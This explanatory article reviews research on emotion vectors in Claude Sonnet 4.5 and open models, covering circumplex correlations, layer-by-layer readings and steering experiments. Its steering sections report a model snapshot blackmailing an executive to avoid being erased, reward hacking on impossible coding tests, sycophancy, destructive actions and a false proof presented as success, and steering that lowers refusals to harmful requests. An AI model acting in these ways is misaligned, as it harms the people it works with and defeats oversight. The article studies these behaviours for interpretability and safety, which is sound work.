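The match is lower for arousal, but arousal is also the less dependable of the two axes in the human data. In the South Korean study *한국어 감정단어의 목록 작성과 차원 탐색*, 박 and 민 (Park and Min) compiled a list of 434 Korean emotion words and mapped 87 of them using similarity-sorting tasks. The first dimension was pleasantness, as in English. The second was not arousal; they tentatively described it as running from emotions focused on other people to emotions focused on oneself, and said other interpretations were possible.

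Earlier Korean studies had not found an arousal dimension either. Park and Min suggest that researchers may have selected words by different criteria, or that Korean emotion words don't imply extreme levels of activation. If word selection is the reason, a list of emotion vectors could also fail to show an arousal dimension because of how it was chosen. "Human judgments" in this comparison therefore means English speakers' judgments of a particular list of English words.

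#### A sanity check

Sofroniew and colleagues claim only that their axes "coarsely" reproduce the affective circumplex. They expect that a simple embedding model, which turns text into vectors without generating anything, might show similar structure if given the same stories or even just the emotion words. They therefore treat the match as a sanity check rather than a surprise.

The evidence is good enough to suggest that the method did not mostly pick up plot details or quirks of style. If it had, there would be little reason to expect its largest axis to line up with pleasantness, and the intervals for both correlations are well above zero. The evidence is weaker for claiming that Claude's arrangement is closer to the human one than some other model's, because differences of about 0.1 in these correlations are within the margin of error.

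In Russell's model, emotion words lie in a ring, with few near the centre. Sofroniew and colleagues plot all 171 words on the two axes, but the two correlations they report test only the axes, not whether the words form a ring. The correlations would be much the same if Claude's words filled a disc or bunched up in a few corners.

### What two axes leave out

The correlations cover positions along only two components, which together account for 41% of the variance. The researchers did not compare the other 59% with human data. The two main axes in Russell's mood questionnaire accounted for only 45.8% of the variation in people's answers, so a large remainder is normal and does not necessarily mean that the model's representations depart from human emotion. However, a questionnaire and a set of vectors are not strictly comparable.

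We can roughly estimate how much of the whole arrangement the human ratings explain. Multiplying each component's share by its squared correlation gives

0.26 × 0.66 + 0.15 × 0.44 ≈ 0.24

Human pleasure and arousal ratings account for about 24% of the variance in the emotion vectors through the first two components. This estimate assumes that the 45 rated words are typical of all 171. The true figure is probably higher because the third component also captures some arousal. The correlation of r = 0.81 does not mean that 81% of the arrangement is human-like.

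Some of the remaining 59% must be meaningful, since it helps to separate families such as anger and fear. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors encode content specific to each cluster as well as the global axes. Another part of the 59% may be residue from the stories, such as their stock physical gestures. Nobody has measured how large each part is.

#### Dominance

Dominance is an obvious candidate for part of the remainder. Russell and Mehrabian's benchmark includes dominance ratings, but Sofroniew and colleagues compared their components only with pleasure and arousal. Hollowell did the same and lists dominance as an open problem, with the third component as the natural place to look.

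The article on Mehrabian's website shows why dominance might matter. It gives these scores for anger and fear:

| | Pleasure | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | −0.51 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Fear | −0.64 | 0.60 | −0.43 |

Anger and fear are 0.13 apart on pleasure and arousal alone. Adding dominance increases the distance to 0.69, because an angry person tends to feel in control and a frightened one does not. Claude's vectors for anger and fear fall into different families. We would expect this if the model represented something like dominance, but also if it had merely learned that angry people shout and frightened people run away.

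Dominance could also explain why the two odd families mix pleasant and unpleasant words. "Competitive Pride" includes both "proud" and "triumphant" and the unpleasant "vengeful" and "spiteful", and most of its words involve asserting oneself over somebody else. "Fear and Overwhelm" includes "terrified" along with "amazed" and "awestruck". In Mehrabian's scheme, amazement and awe are pleasant, but like fear they combine high arousal with low dominance. His example is the interior of a cathedral. But racing hearts in the "surprised" stories would explain the mix in "Fear and Overwhelm" just as well.

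There are reasons not to expect too much from the test. According to *The Madrid Affective Database for Spanish (MADS)*, dominance is under-researched because it accounts for much less of the variation in emotion than valence and arousal do. Russell came to treat such dimensions as part of an emotion's causes and consequences.

Dominance can also be hard to distinguish from valence, because people tend to feel more in control of pleasant things. *Affective norms for 1,586 polish words (ANPW)* reports correlations between the two in several large sets of word ratings, ranging from 0.27 in Dutch to 0.84 in one English set. These sets cover words in general, not just emotion words. But where the correlation is that high, a component could appear to track dominance merely because it tracks pleasantness.

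A convincing test for dominance would have to show that some component predicts dominance ratings after accounting for valence and arousal. The NRC lexicon includes these ratings, so Anthropic could run the test on 161 of its existing vectors without new stories or ratings.

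## In what sense do the vectors stand between input and output?

The match with human ratings concerns how the emotion vectors relate to one another, and doesn't show whether the model uses them. Saying that the vectors lie "between" input and output could be a claim about position, meaning that the model computes them after it takes in the text and before it chooses the next token. It could also be a claim about cause, meaning that they affect which token the model chooses. For example, a thermometer and a valve may both sit on the pipe from a boiler to a radiator, but only the valve affects how warm the room gets.

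Readings of the vectors at different layers and tokens give evidence about position. Steering gives evidence about cause.

### The same arrangement at different depths

To compare the 14 layers, Sofroniew and colleagues first made a table for each layer containing the cosine similarity of every pair of emotions. They then treated each table as one long list of numbers and computed the cosine similarity between the lists from different layers.

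Suppose there were only three emotions. At one layer, the similarities might be 0.8 for joy and excitement, −0.5 for joy and sadness, and −0.4 for excitement and sadness. At a later layer, they might be 0.6, −0.4 and −0.5. The cosine similarity between (0.8, −0.5, −0.4) and (0.6, −0.4, −0.5) is 0.98, so the arrangement has hardly changed. This would be true even if the "joy" vector pointed in different directions at the two layers, because the method compares only the similarities between emotions within each layer.

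By this measure the arrangement is fairly stable in Sonnet 4.5, but it may not be in other models. In one of the two small models that van der Ben and colleagues studied, valence is strong in the early layers and collapses towards the later ones.

The arrangement of the emotion vectors is stable across Sonnet 4.5's layers, but where a given text falls within that arrangement changes with depth. The researchers studied this change using pairs of messages that differ by a single word or digit.

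### From the tone of words to the meaning of the message

In one pair of messages, a user who has been married for ten years says things have been "really good" lately in one version and "really hard" in the other. The messages are otherwise identical. The couple is throwing a big anniversary party tomorrow, with close friends and live music, and the user asks what to do.

At the word "good" or "hard", the "happy" vector's readings differ between the two prompts most in the early layers. Over the sentence about the party, the early layers show almost no difference, as we'd expect if they mainly reflect the tone of the current words. The later layers still show a difference, reflecting that a party with live music sounds cheerful on its own but means something else after a bad year. The gap becomes very pronounced at the colon after "Assistant".

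The wording of the Tylenol pair gives even fewer clues, because the two prompts differ by only one digit. A user feels great, has just taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of the painkiller, and wants help getting more. The smaller dose is safe, but the larger one could be fatal. The early layers show no clear difference at the digit, since "1" and "8" have no emotional tone. In later layers, the "terrified" vector is more active for the larger dose, especially at the colon.

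The user in this example is cheerful in both versions. The higher "terrified" reading begins while the model is still processing the user's words, so it can't simply be a label for what the user is expressing. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret it as the model's assessment of the situation. They also report that, in a related test with a plainer message about back pain, "afraid" rose and "calm" fell as they made the dose more dangerous.

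The third case is negation. Users wrote that they were feeling, or not feeling, a particular emotion. At the emotion word, the early layers gave similar positive readings for both versions, but by the late layers the reading for "not feeling" fell to nearly zero. A few words later, at the end of the user's statement, the readings differed even in the early layers. The difference at the colon appeared only in the later layers.

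Another sixteen scenarios involved two people with different emotions. When a later sentence referred to one of them with a word such as "her", the early layers showed little of that person's emotion. It reappeared in the later layers, which suggests that the model had retrieved it from the earlier sentence.

Each of these comparisons uses only a few hand-written prompts, so they illustrate the pattern but don't measure it well. But the dosage case is hard to explain by wording, because the two messages differ only in a digit. If the vectors responded only to emotional words, that change should have made no difference.

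### The colon before the reply

The colon after "Assistant" is the same character in every conversation, so any difference in the readings there must come from what the model has brought forward from earlier tokens. The colon is also the last position before the reply, and the model uses the activation there to produce the reply's first token.

To separate the user's emotion from the Assistant's, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight user messages where the two should differ. In one, the user has put an entire retirement fund into a new cryptocurrency. In another, the user has had sharp chest pains for weeks and is sure they are nothing serious. The researchers had the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply, then compared emotion readings at the punctuation ending the user's message, at the colon, and across the reply.

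Readings at the colon correlated with those in the reply at r = 0.87, compared with r = 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. They account for about 76% and 35% of the variation in the reply's readings, respectively, so readings at the colon predict the reply's tone considerably better than readings at the user's last token. In the retirement fund example, the reply opens by expressing concern.

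Both correlations may come partly from differences in the vectors' typical levels. If "loving" is usually high and "hostile" usually low, readings at any two positions will tend to agree when all the emotions are pooled. But this would not obviously explain why the correlation is so much higher for the colon. A more important limit is that 20 tokens cover only a reply's opening, and the tone of a long answer can change.

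The researchers describe the vectors as "local", meaning that they reflect the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming words rather than a lasting mood (a later section discusses this difference from human emotion). Their readings are therefore positioned between input and output, starting close to the words of the input and ending close to the words of the output. But a reading might predict a reply without helping to cause it.

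### What steering adds

To find out, the researchers changed the activations and watched the output. Their steering strengths are fractions of the usual length of an activation. If h is the model's activation at some token, v is the emotion vector, N is the average length of activations at that layer and s is the strength, steering replaces h with

h′ = h + s × N × (v / |v|)

At s = 0.05, the researchers add a vector that points in the emotion's direction and is 5% as long as a typical activation. A negative s reverses the vector's direction.

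We can compare these steering strengths with the levels that occur without steering. If an activation of average length has a cosine similarity of 0 with the vector, steering at strength s raises the similarity to s / √(1 + s²), which is about 0.05 for s = 0.05 and 0.45 for s = 0.5. In a set of neutral and emotionally charged prompts, the final model's average readings at the colon ranged from −0.044 for "impatient" to 0.050 for "empathetic". A strength of 0.05 is therefore a large push but on the same scale as ordinary readings, while 0.5 is far outside that scale. The comparison is rough, because averages hide brief peaks and steering can act on many tokens and layers at once.

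This matters for what follows. The blackmail and cheating experiments used strengths of up to 0.1, and the preference experiment used 0.5.

The simplest experiment also used a steering strength of 0.5. The researchers asked the model how an unspecified man feels and steered it as it began its answer. Each vector made the matching emotion word more likely and the others less likely. When they asked the model how it felt, related words also became more likely. For example, the "desperate" vector also raised the probability of "angry" and "afraid". These results confirm that the vectors affect emotional language, which is the minimum one would expect.

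### Preferences between tasks

For the preference experiment, the researchers wrote 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked the model to choose between every pair of activities, in both orders, for a total of 64 × 63 = 4,032 questions. They compared the scores the model gave to "A" and "B" as its next token instead of reading a written answer.

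They turned the choices into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. An activity gains points when the model prefers it, and gains more for beating a highly ranked rival. On the standard scale, the chance that activity a beats activity b is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a) / 400))

where R_a and R_b are their scores. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and the fraud 583.

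Next they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and took readings over the words describing the activity. Activities with higher "blissful" readings tended to have higher Elo scores (r = 0.71), and those with higher "hostile" readings tended to have lower scores (r = −0.74). But working on something boring scored only 1,159 despite having one of the higher "blissful" readings, and openly admitting uncertainty ranked first of the 64 activities with a "blissful" reading close to zero.

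The researchers then divided the activities into two equal groups and steered only on the words of one group. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. If the model would otherwise choose two activities equally often, a gain of 212 points for one means the model would choose it about 77% of the time, and a loss of 303 means about 15%.

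The researchers repeated this steering experiment with 35 vectors. Vectors whose readings correlated more strongly with preference before steering also tended to raise preference more when used for steering (r = 0.85 across the vectors). There would be little reason to expect this match if the readings merely accompanied the model's preferences.

However, the 35 results are not independent confirmations, because the vectors vary mainly in valence and one pleasantness direction could produce most of the pattern. In support of this, Claude's own valence ratings correlate at r = 0.76 with how strongly each vector's readings track preference. The researchers also chose the 35 vectors to include both positive and negative links with preference, and a wide spread tends to raise a correlation.

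Sofroniew and colleagues repeated the experiment at different layers. The "blissful" and "hostile" readings tracked preference about equally well across layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle ones. The other layers therefore contain the information, but changing it there has little effect on the choice. The researchers suggest that attention in the middle layers may look up the emotional tone of each option when the model decides.

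The main weakness is that the +212 and −303 figures come from steering at a strength of 0.5. The researchers also asked the model to describe the activities while they steered it. With "blissful" at 0.3, it called defrauding the elderly "a delightful and heartwarming activity", so it still recognised the task but described it in a perverse tone. At 0.5, it described brightening someone's day and didn't mention fraud. Part of the effect may therefore come from the model no longer recognising what the option was, and choosing something vaguely pleasant over a real task.

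The questions also measure only which option the model says it prefers, not whether it would work harder at one task or avoid another.

### Blackmail

The blackmail scenario described at the start involves a sequence of reasoning and action. The assistant has seven minutes before the executive erases it, and it can think in a private scratchpad before sending emails.

The 22% rate without steering comes from this one scenario. Sofroniew and colleagues, in their summary for general readers, instead describe it as the rate across a suite of scenarios, but the full paper is more specific. These are the rates with and without steering:

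| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" at +0.05 | 72% |
| "Desperate" at −0.05 | 0% |
| "Calm" at +0.05 | 0% |
| "Calm" at −0.05 | 66% |

The researchers used the early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognises the scenario as a test so often that it never blackmails in it. The table is therefore weak evidence of how often the released model would misbehave, but it shows that moderate steering along these two directions can change what a version of the model does.

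The steered transcripts also differ in tone. Adding "desperate" makes the scratchpad more frantic, and the model concludes that a threat is its only chance of survival. Subtracting "calm" produces panicked text in capital letters.

The blackmail rate can also fall without the assistant behaving any better. When the researchers subtracted "calm" at the maximum strength of 0.1, the assistant often emailed the whole company about the affair. That doesn't count as blackmail, because the executive gets no chance to give in.

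The researchers have some evidence that steering disrupts the model's judgment only when it pushes the activations in certain directions. They built another set of vectors from dialogues in which characters hide an emotion, such as staying outwardly calm when passed over for promotion. Steering with these "deflection" vectors had little or no effect on blackmail.

### Cheating and flattery

The cheating experiment used seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution can pass. The model can admit this or pass the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. As the strength of the "desperate" vector went from −0.1 to +0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. Over the same range for the "calm" vector, it fell from about 65% to about 10%.

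In one task, the model must add up a list of numbers faster than Python's built-in function allows. The numbers in every test list happen to be evenly spaced, so a formula can sum them almost instantly. The model exploited this in 30% of attempts without steering, in every attempt when steered with the "desperate" vector at a strength of +0.05, and in none at −0.05.

In one example with the "desperate" vector added at a strength of +0.05, the model's program checks ten numbers and treats the rest as following the same pattern. If one of the skipped numbers broke the pattern, the program would return a wrong total without warning. Yet the model's reasoning shows no signs of desperation. Subtracting the "calm" vector led to the same kind of cheating, but with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." The emotional tone of the text therefore doesn't reliably show how much the vector is influencing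 the model.

Steering involved a trade-off between sycophancy (agreeing with users when the model shouldn't) and harshness. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it harsher. In one test, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and proposed sealing a dated painting with a witness. With "loving" at +0.1, it called the paintings a profound gift. With "loving" at −0.1, it made similar arguments to the unsteered reply, but more bluntly.

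### Does the map predict the effects?

If valence and arousal organise the vectors, we might hope to predict what a vector does from its place on the map. For preferences this works fairly well, since pleasant emotions mostly raise them. Blackmail is a harder test. Here are six vectors, with their positions on the circumplex placed by hand:

| Vector | Valence | Arousal | Effect on blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
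| Happy | Pleasant | High | Adding it lowers the rate |
| Calm | Pleasant | Low | Adding it lowers the rate |
| Sad | Unpleasant | Low | Adding it lowers the rate |
| Desperate | Unpleasant | High | Adding it raises the rate |
| Angry | Unpleasant | High | Adding a little raises the rate; adding more lowers it |
| Nervous | Unpleasant | High | Subtracting it raises the rate |

Neither valence nor arousal alone explains these effects. "Happy" and "sad" are opposite in valence, but both lower the rate. "Happy" and "desperate" are both high in arousal, but "desperate" raises the rate.

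Emotions that are both unpleasant and activated don't all encourage blackmail. "Desperate" does, and so does "angry" at first, with its effect peaking at a strength of about 0.025. The effect then falls, partly because at 0.1 the assistant is so enraged that it tells everyone about the affair, which doesn't count as blackmail. But taking away "nervous" made blackmail more common. In the transcripts, the assistant usually shows some concern even when it goes on to blackmail, but without nervousness it is confident and has few moral reservations, which may explain the increase.

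These differences make sense given what the emotions lead people to do. A desperate person takes risks that a nervous person avoids, although both feel tense and unhappy. Much of what affects blackmail therefore seems to lie outside the two main axes, in the part of the arrangement that the comparison with human ratings did not test.

Results from Claude Mythos Preview further weaken any simple rule about valence. Peiris reports, from Anthropic's documentation of that model, that vectors for pleasant emotions made it more likely to take destructive actions during tasks, while vectors for unpleasant ones made it stop and think. Its preferences also correlated more consistently with arousal (0.35 to 0.43 across the models Anthropic compared) than with valence (−0.14 to 0.22). In Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, preferences followed valence. Anthropic concluded that the readings in the later work reflected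 engagement with a task more than pleasure.

#### Steering along the axes themselves

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested the axes more directly in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. They estimated a valence and an arousal direction in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, then steered along each separately.

Changing arousal affected refusals more consistently across the sets of requests than changing valence did. On one set of harmful requests, raising arousal at the maximum strength lowered Llama's refusal rate from about 87% to 5%. Lowering arousal made refusals more common on other sets. Random directions changed the refusal rate by no more than 2 or 3 percentage points, which is good evidence that the arousal direction matters.

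However, the drop to 5% is less impressive than it looks, because arousal steering at that strength produced abnormal output in 29 to 71% of cases. At less than a quarter of the strength, where such failures were rare, refusals moved from 86.5% to only 82.5% when steering in one direction and 90% in the other.

The same study found that raising arousal made Llama agree more often with opinions that users had stated. In Claude, adding the "calm" vector increased sycophancy, although calm is low in arousal. The two results may be compatible, since calm is also pleasant and the tests were different. Llama answered multiple-choice opinion questions, while Claude was tested on whether it pushed back on unlikely claims. Still, a rule found for an axis in one model may not predict what a particular emotion vector does in another.

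Sun and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't involve anything like a motive. In Llama, 83% of refusals begin with "I", usually as part of "I can't", while compliant replies are more likely to begin with words such as "Here". The refusal words lie towards the unpleasant, low-arousal part of the map. Steering towards high arousal therefore makes "Here" more likely relative to "I can't", and the rest of the reply follows from its opening.

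The researchers tested this by freezing the scores of 21 such words after the first token, so the model could no longer adjust them as it wrote. Refusals fell from 86.5% to 26%, while freezing the scores of 21 random words made no difference. These words are clearly important to refusal, although the researchers don't claim that steering works only through them.

Something similar could happen in Claude's blackmail scenario. The "desperate" vector promotes the word "urgent". Once the scratchpad is full of urgent language, the model has to continue a text about someone running out of time, and a threat is a plausible next step. This explanation fits the frantic blackmail transcripts well, but it fits the composed cheating transcripts less well because the vector changed the decision there without producing obvious emotional words.

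### What steering can and cannot prove

Steering shows that a direction affects the model's later computations. Adding the "desperate" vector raises the rate of blackmail and subtracting it lowers the rate, so the vector influences behavior as well as correlating with it. Even *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, which disputes that Claude's representations work as human emotions do, accepts that they modulate its output.

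It is harder to show that the vector explains what the model does without steering. Artificially increasing "desperate" can cause blackmail even if the blackmail that occurs in 22% of cases without steering has some other cause.

The researchers do have evidence from unsteered runs. They wrote six versions of the blackmail scenario and ran each 50 times. Versions with higher "desperate" readings and lower "calm" readings tended to produce more blackmail, and the readings already differed on the prompt, before the assistant had written anything. In a cheating transcript, "desperate" rose after each failed test and fell once the shortcut worked. We'd expect these patterns if the vector mattered in ordinary runs. But six versions are very few, and a more threatening prompt could raise both the reading and the rate of blackmail without one causing the other.

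Subtracting "desperate" comes closer to answering the question, since it reduced blackmail from 22% to zero. Even so, subtraction may push the reading well below its normal level. It could make the assistant unusually unconcerned instead of merely removing the desperation that the scenario had produced. A more precise test would hold the reading at its everyday level, c, throughout the run. With u as the emotion vector scaled to length 1, the change at each token would be

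h′ = h + (c − h · u) × u

If blackmail stayed near 22%, the natural rise in "desperate" could not be necessary for it. If blackmail nearly disappeared, the case that this rise helps cause blackmail in unsteered runs would be much stronger.

Sofroniew and colleagues say that emotion representations are "certainly not the only causal factors" in these behaviours. Blackmail also requires the model to notice the affair, understand that it gives leverage and work out whom to threaten. We can't tell from the experiments how much of the variation between runs each factor explains.

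#### Desperation or having no options?

We also cannot determine from steering whether we have named the direction correctly. If the "desperate" vector partly encodes having no good options left, as Peiris suggests, adding it would encourage drastic measures whether or not anything emotional was involved.

Peiris cites the model's composed tone while cheating as evidence for this view, arguing that if desperation were driving the behaviour, increasing it should make the model visibly desperate. This argument is not convincing on its own, because people can act out of desperation while writing a businesslike email, and training may have taught the model to keep a professional tone when it writes code.

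A better argument comes from Mythos Preview, where a vector for perfectionism, a personality trait, reduced destructive actions in much the same way as the vectors for unpleasant emotions. These vectors may have caution in common, and emotion may be only one way of producing it.

Peiris also discusses an episode in which Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose while the model was stuck and fell when it settled on a trivial approach. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris considers this odd for an emotion, because nothing had been achieved. But people's satisfaction depends on whether they think they have succeeded, and students often hand in wrong answers with relief, so the episode is compatible with either interpretation.

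Timing could help separate them. Peiris proposes looking for internal patterns associated with cheating and checking whether they become active before, during or after the rise in "desperate". If the model already represents the shortcut before "desperate" rises, the rise did not prompt it to look for one. If "desperate" rises first, it could still be a by-product of being stuck, so the timing would have to be combined with a test that holds the "desperate" reading steady.

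## Does the same structure appear in other models?

Sofroniew and colleagues studied a single model, whose weights Anthropic does not publish. They expected their broad findings to hold in other models, with differences in the details. Researchers have since looked for the same structure in about twenty models that anyone can download. Every study that compared its results with ratings of pleasantness found a match. The results for arousal are less consistent, which seems to be largely because the studies used different methods.

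### A close replication in Gemma 2 27B

The closest test is Hollowell's September 2026 replication in Gemma 2 27B, a base model with no training as an assistant. Hollowell kept every setting that Anthropic had disclosed and did not tune the remaining choices to make Gemma's results match Claude's. He ran Gemma on the new set of 205,200 stories by Sonnet 4.5 described earlier and computed the vectors at layer 31 of 46, about two-thirds of the way through.

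| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on the first component | 26 or 27% | 26.7% |
| Variance on the second component | 14 or 15% | 13.4% |
| First component with human pleasure ratings | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Second component with human arousal ratings | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The correlations use the same 45 rated words as Anthropic's. The 95% intervals for Gemma are 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal. Both contain Claude's figures, so Gemma's lower valence correlation (0.72, compared with Claude's 0.81) doesn't show that its valence axis is worse. When Hollowell shuffled the ratings among the words 5,000 times, no shuffle produced a correlation as high as the real ones. The two axes are distinct, since the first component barely correlates with arousal (−0.13) and the second barely correlates with pleasure (−0.02).

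Gemma's representations of similar emotions are also close together. The cosine similarity is 0.987 between "afraid" and "scared" and 0.977 between "joyful" and "happy".

The ten families are harder to compare because the clustering changes with its random starting point. Hollowell measured the agreement between groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than chance. Across 50 starting points, Gemma's groupings agreed with one another at 0.686 on average, and with Claude's published families at 0.660. Gemma's families therefore match Claude's almost as well as they match those from another run on Gemma. Most of the differences in family boundaries are too unstable to be evidence about the models.

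The families for joy, anger and fear are the most stable, and they match Claude's most closely. "Infatuated" is among the least stable words. Its only strong tie is to "aroused", and its other ties are weak and scattered across several families.

#### A sharp change partway through

Hollowell also compared the arrangement at every layer with the one at layer 31, using Sofroniew and colleagues' method of comparing similarity tables. The score is about 0.89 in the first twelve layers and 0.90 in the next ten. It rises across layers 22 to 26, then stays at 0.999 from layer 27 to layer 34. Fixed word vectors already reach 0.88 before any layer runs, so the early scores don't show that the first layers contribute much to the arrangement (see the next section).

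The arrangement of the emotions settles at about the depth where the vectors begin to promote the matching emotion words. At each layer, Hollowell converted the emotion vectors into scores for all 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary and looked up the rank of each emotion's own word. The median rank improved from around 23,700 at layer 22 to 5,400 at layer 23.

This may not be specific to emotion, since vectors for any concept might become readable at that depth. Hollowell suggests testing this by running the same measurement on words unrelated to emotion.

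### Valence at different depths

Van der Ben and colleagues tested two much smaller models, both trained as assistants: Apertus-8B, whose training data are public, and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. At their best layers, the first component correlates with human valence ratings at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma.

In Apertus, the correlation is near zero for the first half of the layers, then climbs to between 0.57 and 0.69 by layer 21, depending on which stories the model reads. In Gemma-4-E4B, it is at least 0.75 at layer 16, then falls to less than 0.14 at layer 17 and stays at or below about 0.2 in later layers.

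The peaks are the best scores from 31 layers in one model and 40 in the other, so they look somewhat stronger than scores from a layer chosen in advance. Anthropic's 0.81 comes from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. At that depth, Apertus scores 0.69 or 0.57, but Gemma-4-E4B scores 0.02 or 0.10, so a test of that layer alone would have found no valence axis in Gemma-4-E4B.

That conclusion would probably have been wrong. Van der Ben and colleagues also measured how similar the whole arrangement is between layers, on a scale where 1 means identical. In Gemma-4-E4B, every pair of layers scores at least 0.73, so much of the arrangement remains when the correlation drops. The first component shows only the largest difference among the vectors. If some other difference grows larger at layer 17, valence moves to a later component without disappearing. Correlating the later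 components with the ratings would show whether this happened.

The direction that represents valence can also change from layer to layer. When Apertus reads its own stories, the valence directions at any two layers have a cosine similarity of at most 0.49, so a vector that makes text more cheerful at layer 25 might have little effect at layer 15.

### The dispute over arousal

Gemma 2's arousal correlation of 0.67 is nearly the same as Claude's, but Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated because Hollowell also requires each axis to stay stable across layers and across emotion lists of different sizes.

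The result for valence holds across layers and when the set of words changes, but the result for arousal does not. After Hollowell fixed which end of the second component counts as positive, that component's correlation with arousal was 0.47 at layer 17, −0.41 at layer 26 and 0.67 at layer 31. When Hollowell recomputed the components from only the 45 rated words, the second one no longer lined up with arousal.

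This is a strict standard, and nobody has applied it in full to Claude. Claude's arousal axis might fail too, since Sofroniew and colleagues found that arousal shifts between the second and third components. Gemma still has information about arousal even though its arousal axis fails. At layer 26, the second component alone captures little of it, but the second and third together correlate with human arousal ratings at 0.71.

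#### Why one study found no arousal component

Sun and colleagues gave their three models Reddit comments that human raters had labelled with one of 27 emotions. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations at the comments' last tokens and subtracted the average for neutral comments. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first component correlated with valence at up to 0.89. No single component correlated with arousal at more than 0.54, but a weighted combination of several reached 0.87.

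These results are compatible if arousal is spread over more than one component. Principal components are uncorrelated with each other, so if arousal lies along the second and third, their correlations with it combine as

R² = r₂² + r₃²

where R is the correlation for the best combination of the two. In Gemma 2 at layer 31, R is the 0.75 mentioned earlier. If arousal were split evenly between the components, each would have a correlation of 0.75 / √2 ≈ 0.53, which is about what Sun and colleagues found for their best one.

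The 0.87 correlation may be inflated, because fitting weights to only 27 ratings can produce a high correlation by chance. In ordinary regression with n ratings and k components unrelated to them, the expected R² is k/(n − 1). Ten such components would give an R² of about 10/26 ≈ 0.38, or a correlation of roughly 0.6. Sun and colleagues used a form of regression that reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

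They also tested the fitted axes on 44,728 single words that people had rated. The correlation with the ratings was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. They argue that arousal depends on context that a single word doesn't provide. This is plausible, but it also means their strongest evidence for an arousal direction comes from steering, which made the models' writing more or less activated.

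#### Is it the number of emotions?

Hollowell attributes the disagreement to the length of the emotion list. Arousal was on Gemma's second component with all 171 words, but in random sets of 27 of them it moved off that component about two-thirds of the time, and the median correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43. With the full list, arousal stayed on the second component after other changes that might have explained the disagreement. The correlation was 0.62 without the step that removes neutral variation, and 0.64 with ratings from the lexicon that Sun and colleagues used, which cover 161 of the words.

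That last figure also eases the concern about having only 45 rated words. At least in Gemma, the arousal correlation hardly changes with more than three times as many words.

A short word list could matter because Gemma's second and third components explain similar shares of the variance, 13.4% and 11.6%. Dropping most of the words can easily swap or blend the two components, as can moving to another layer.

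But a long list isn't enough to produce an arousal axis. The correlations that van der Ben and colleagues found with all 171 words were much weaker and, as mentioned earlier, depended on the stories:

| Model | Text it read | Emotions | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude's stories | 171 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Claude's stories | 171 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus's stories | 171 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
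| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4's stories | 171 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus's stories | 171 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4's stories | 171 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reddit comments | 27 | 0.89 | 0.54 |

The valence column is for the first component and the arousal column is for the second, except in Llama, where the arousal column is for the best single component. Small differences between rows mean little, because the figures for the three smaller models are peaks across layers and Llama's are correlations with its own ratings of the emotion words.

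Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that arousal is clearer in Gemma-4's stories because the stories contain more physical signs of it and vary more in intensity, but the researchers haven't analysed the texts to check.

Hollowell has shown that a short word list can hide the arousal axis in Gemma 2, but not that it hid the axis in Llama, because the text, the models and the place where the researchers read the activations also differed. I think the safest reading is that these models usually represent arousal to some degree, but that whether it gets its own component depends on the words, the stories and the layer. Valence also depends on the layer, but is much less sensitive to the words and stories.

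### A circle or a V?

As noted earlier, matching Russell's two axes doesn't show that a model's emotions form a ring, as they do in his model.

Sun and colleagues tested directly whether the emotions form a ring. They fitted a circle to the emotions in each model, measured each emotion's distance from the centre, and divided the average distance by the standard deviation of those distances. In a perfect ring the distances would not vary, so the ratio would be infinite. They report ratios of 4.08 for Llama, 3.13 for Qwen3-8B and 2.76 for Qwen3-14B.

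A filled disc makes a useful comparison. If points are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, their average distance from the centre is 2/3 and the standard deviation is √(1/18), so the ratio is

(2/3) / √(1/18) = 2√2 ≈ 2.83

Llama's emotion representations are more ring-like than that. Qwen3-14B's are not, and with only 27 points, Qwen3-8B's are not clearly more ring-like either. The evidence for a ring rather than two axes is therefore good only for Llama.

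In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) found a different shape using the same collection of Reddit comments. They asked Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to name the emotion in each comment and kept the activations from correct answers. For each pair of emotions, they trained a simple classifier to tell the activations apart. They placed the two emotions further apart on a map when the classifier was more accurate.

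The resulting maps are V-shaped, with neutral comments at the bottom, pleasant emotions up one arm, and unpleasant ones up the other. Some psychologists prefer this shape to Russell's circle because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant feelings both tend to be more activated than mild ones.

Choi and Weber rotated and scaled each map to fit human valence and arousal ratings for 17 of the emotions, then repeated the fit with shuffled labels. The correct labels fit significantly better than the shuffled ones in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, 17 of 32 in Mistral and 34 of 80 in Llama. Chance alone would produce about one significant layer in twenty.

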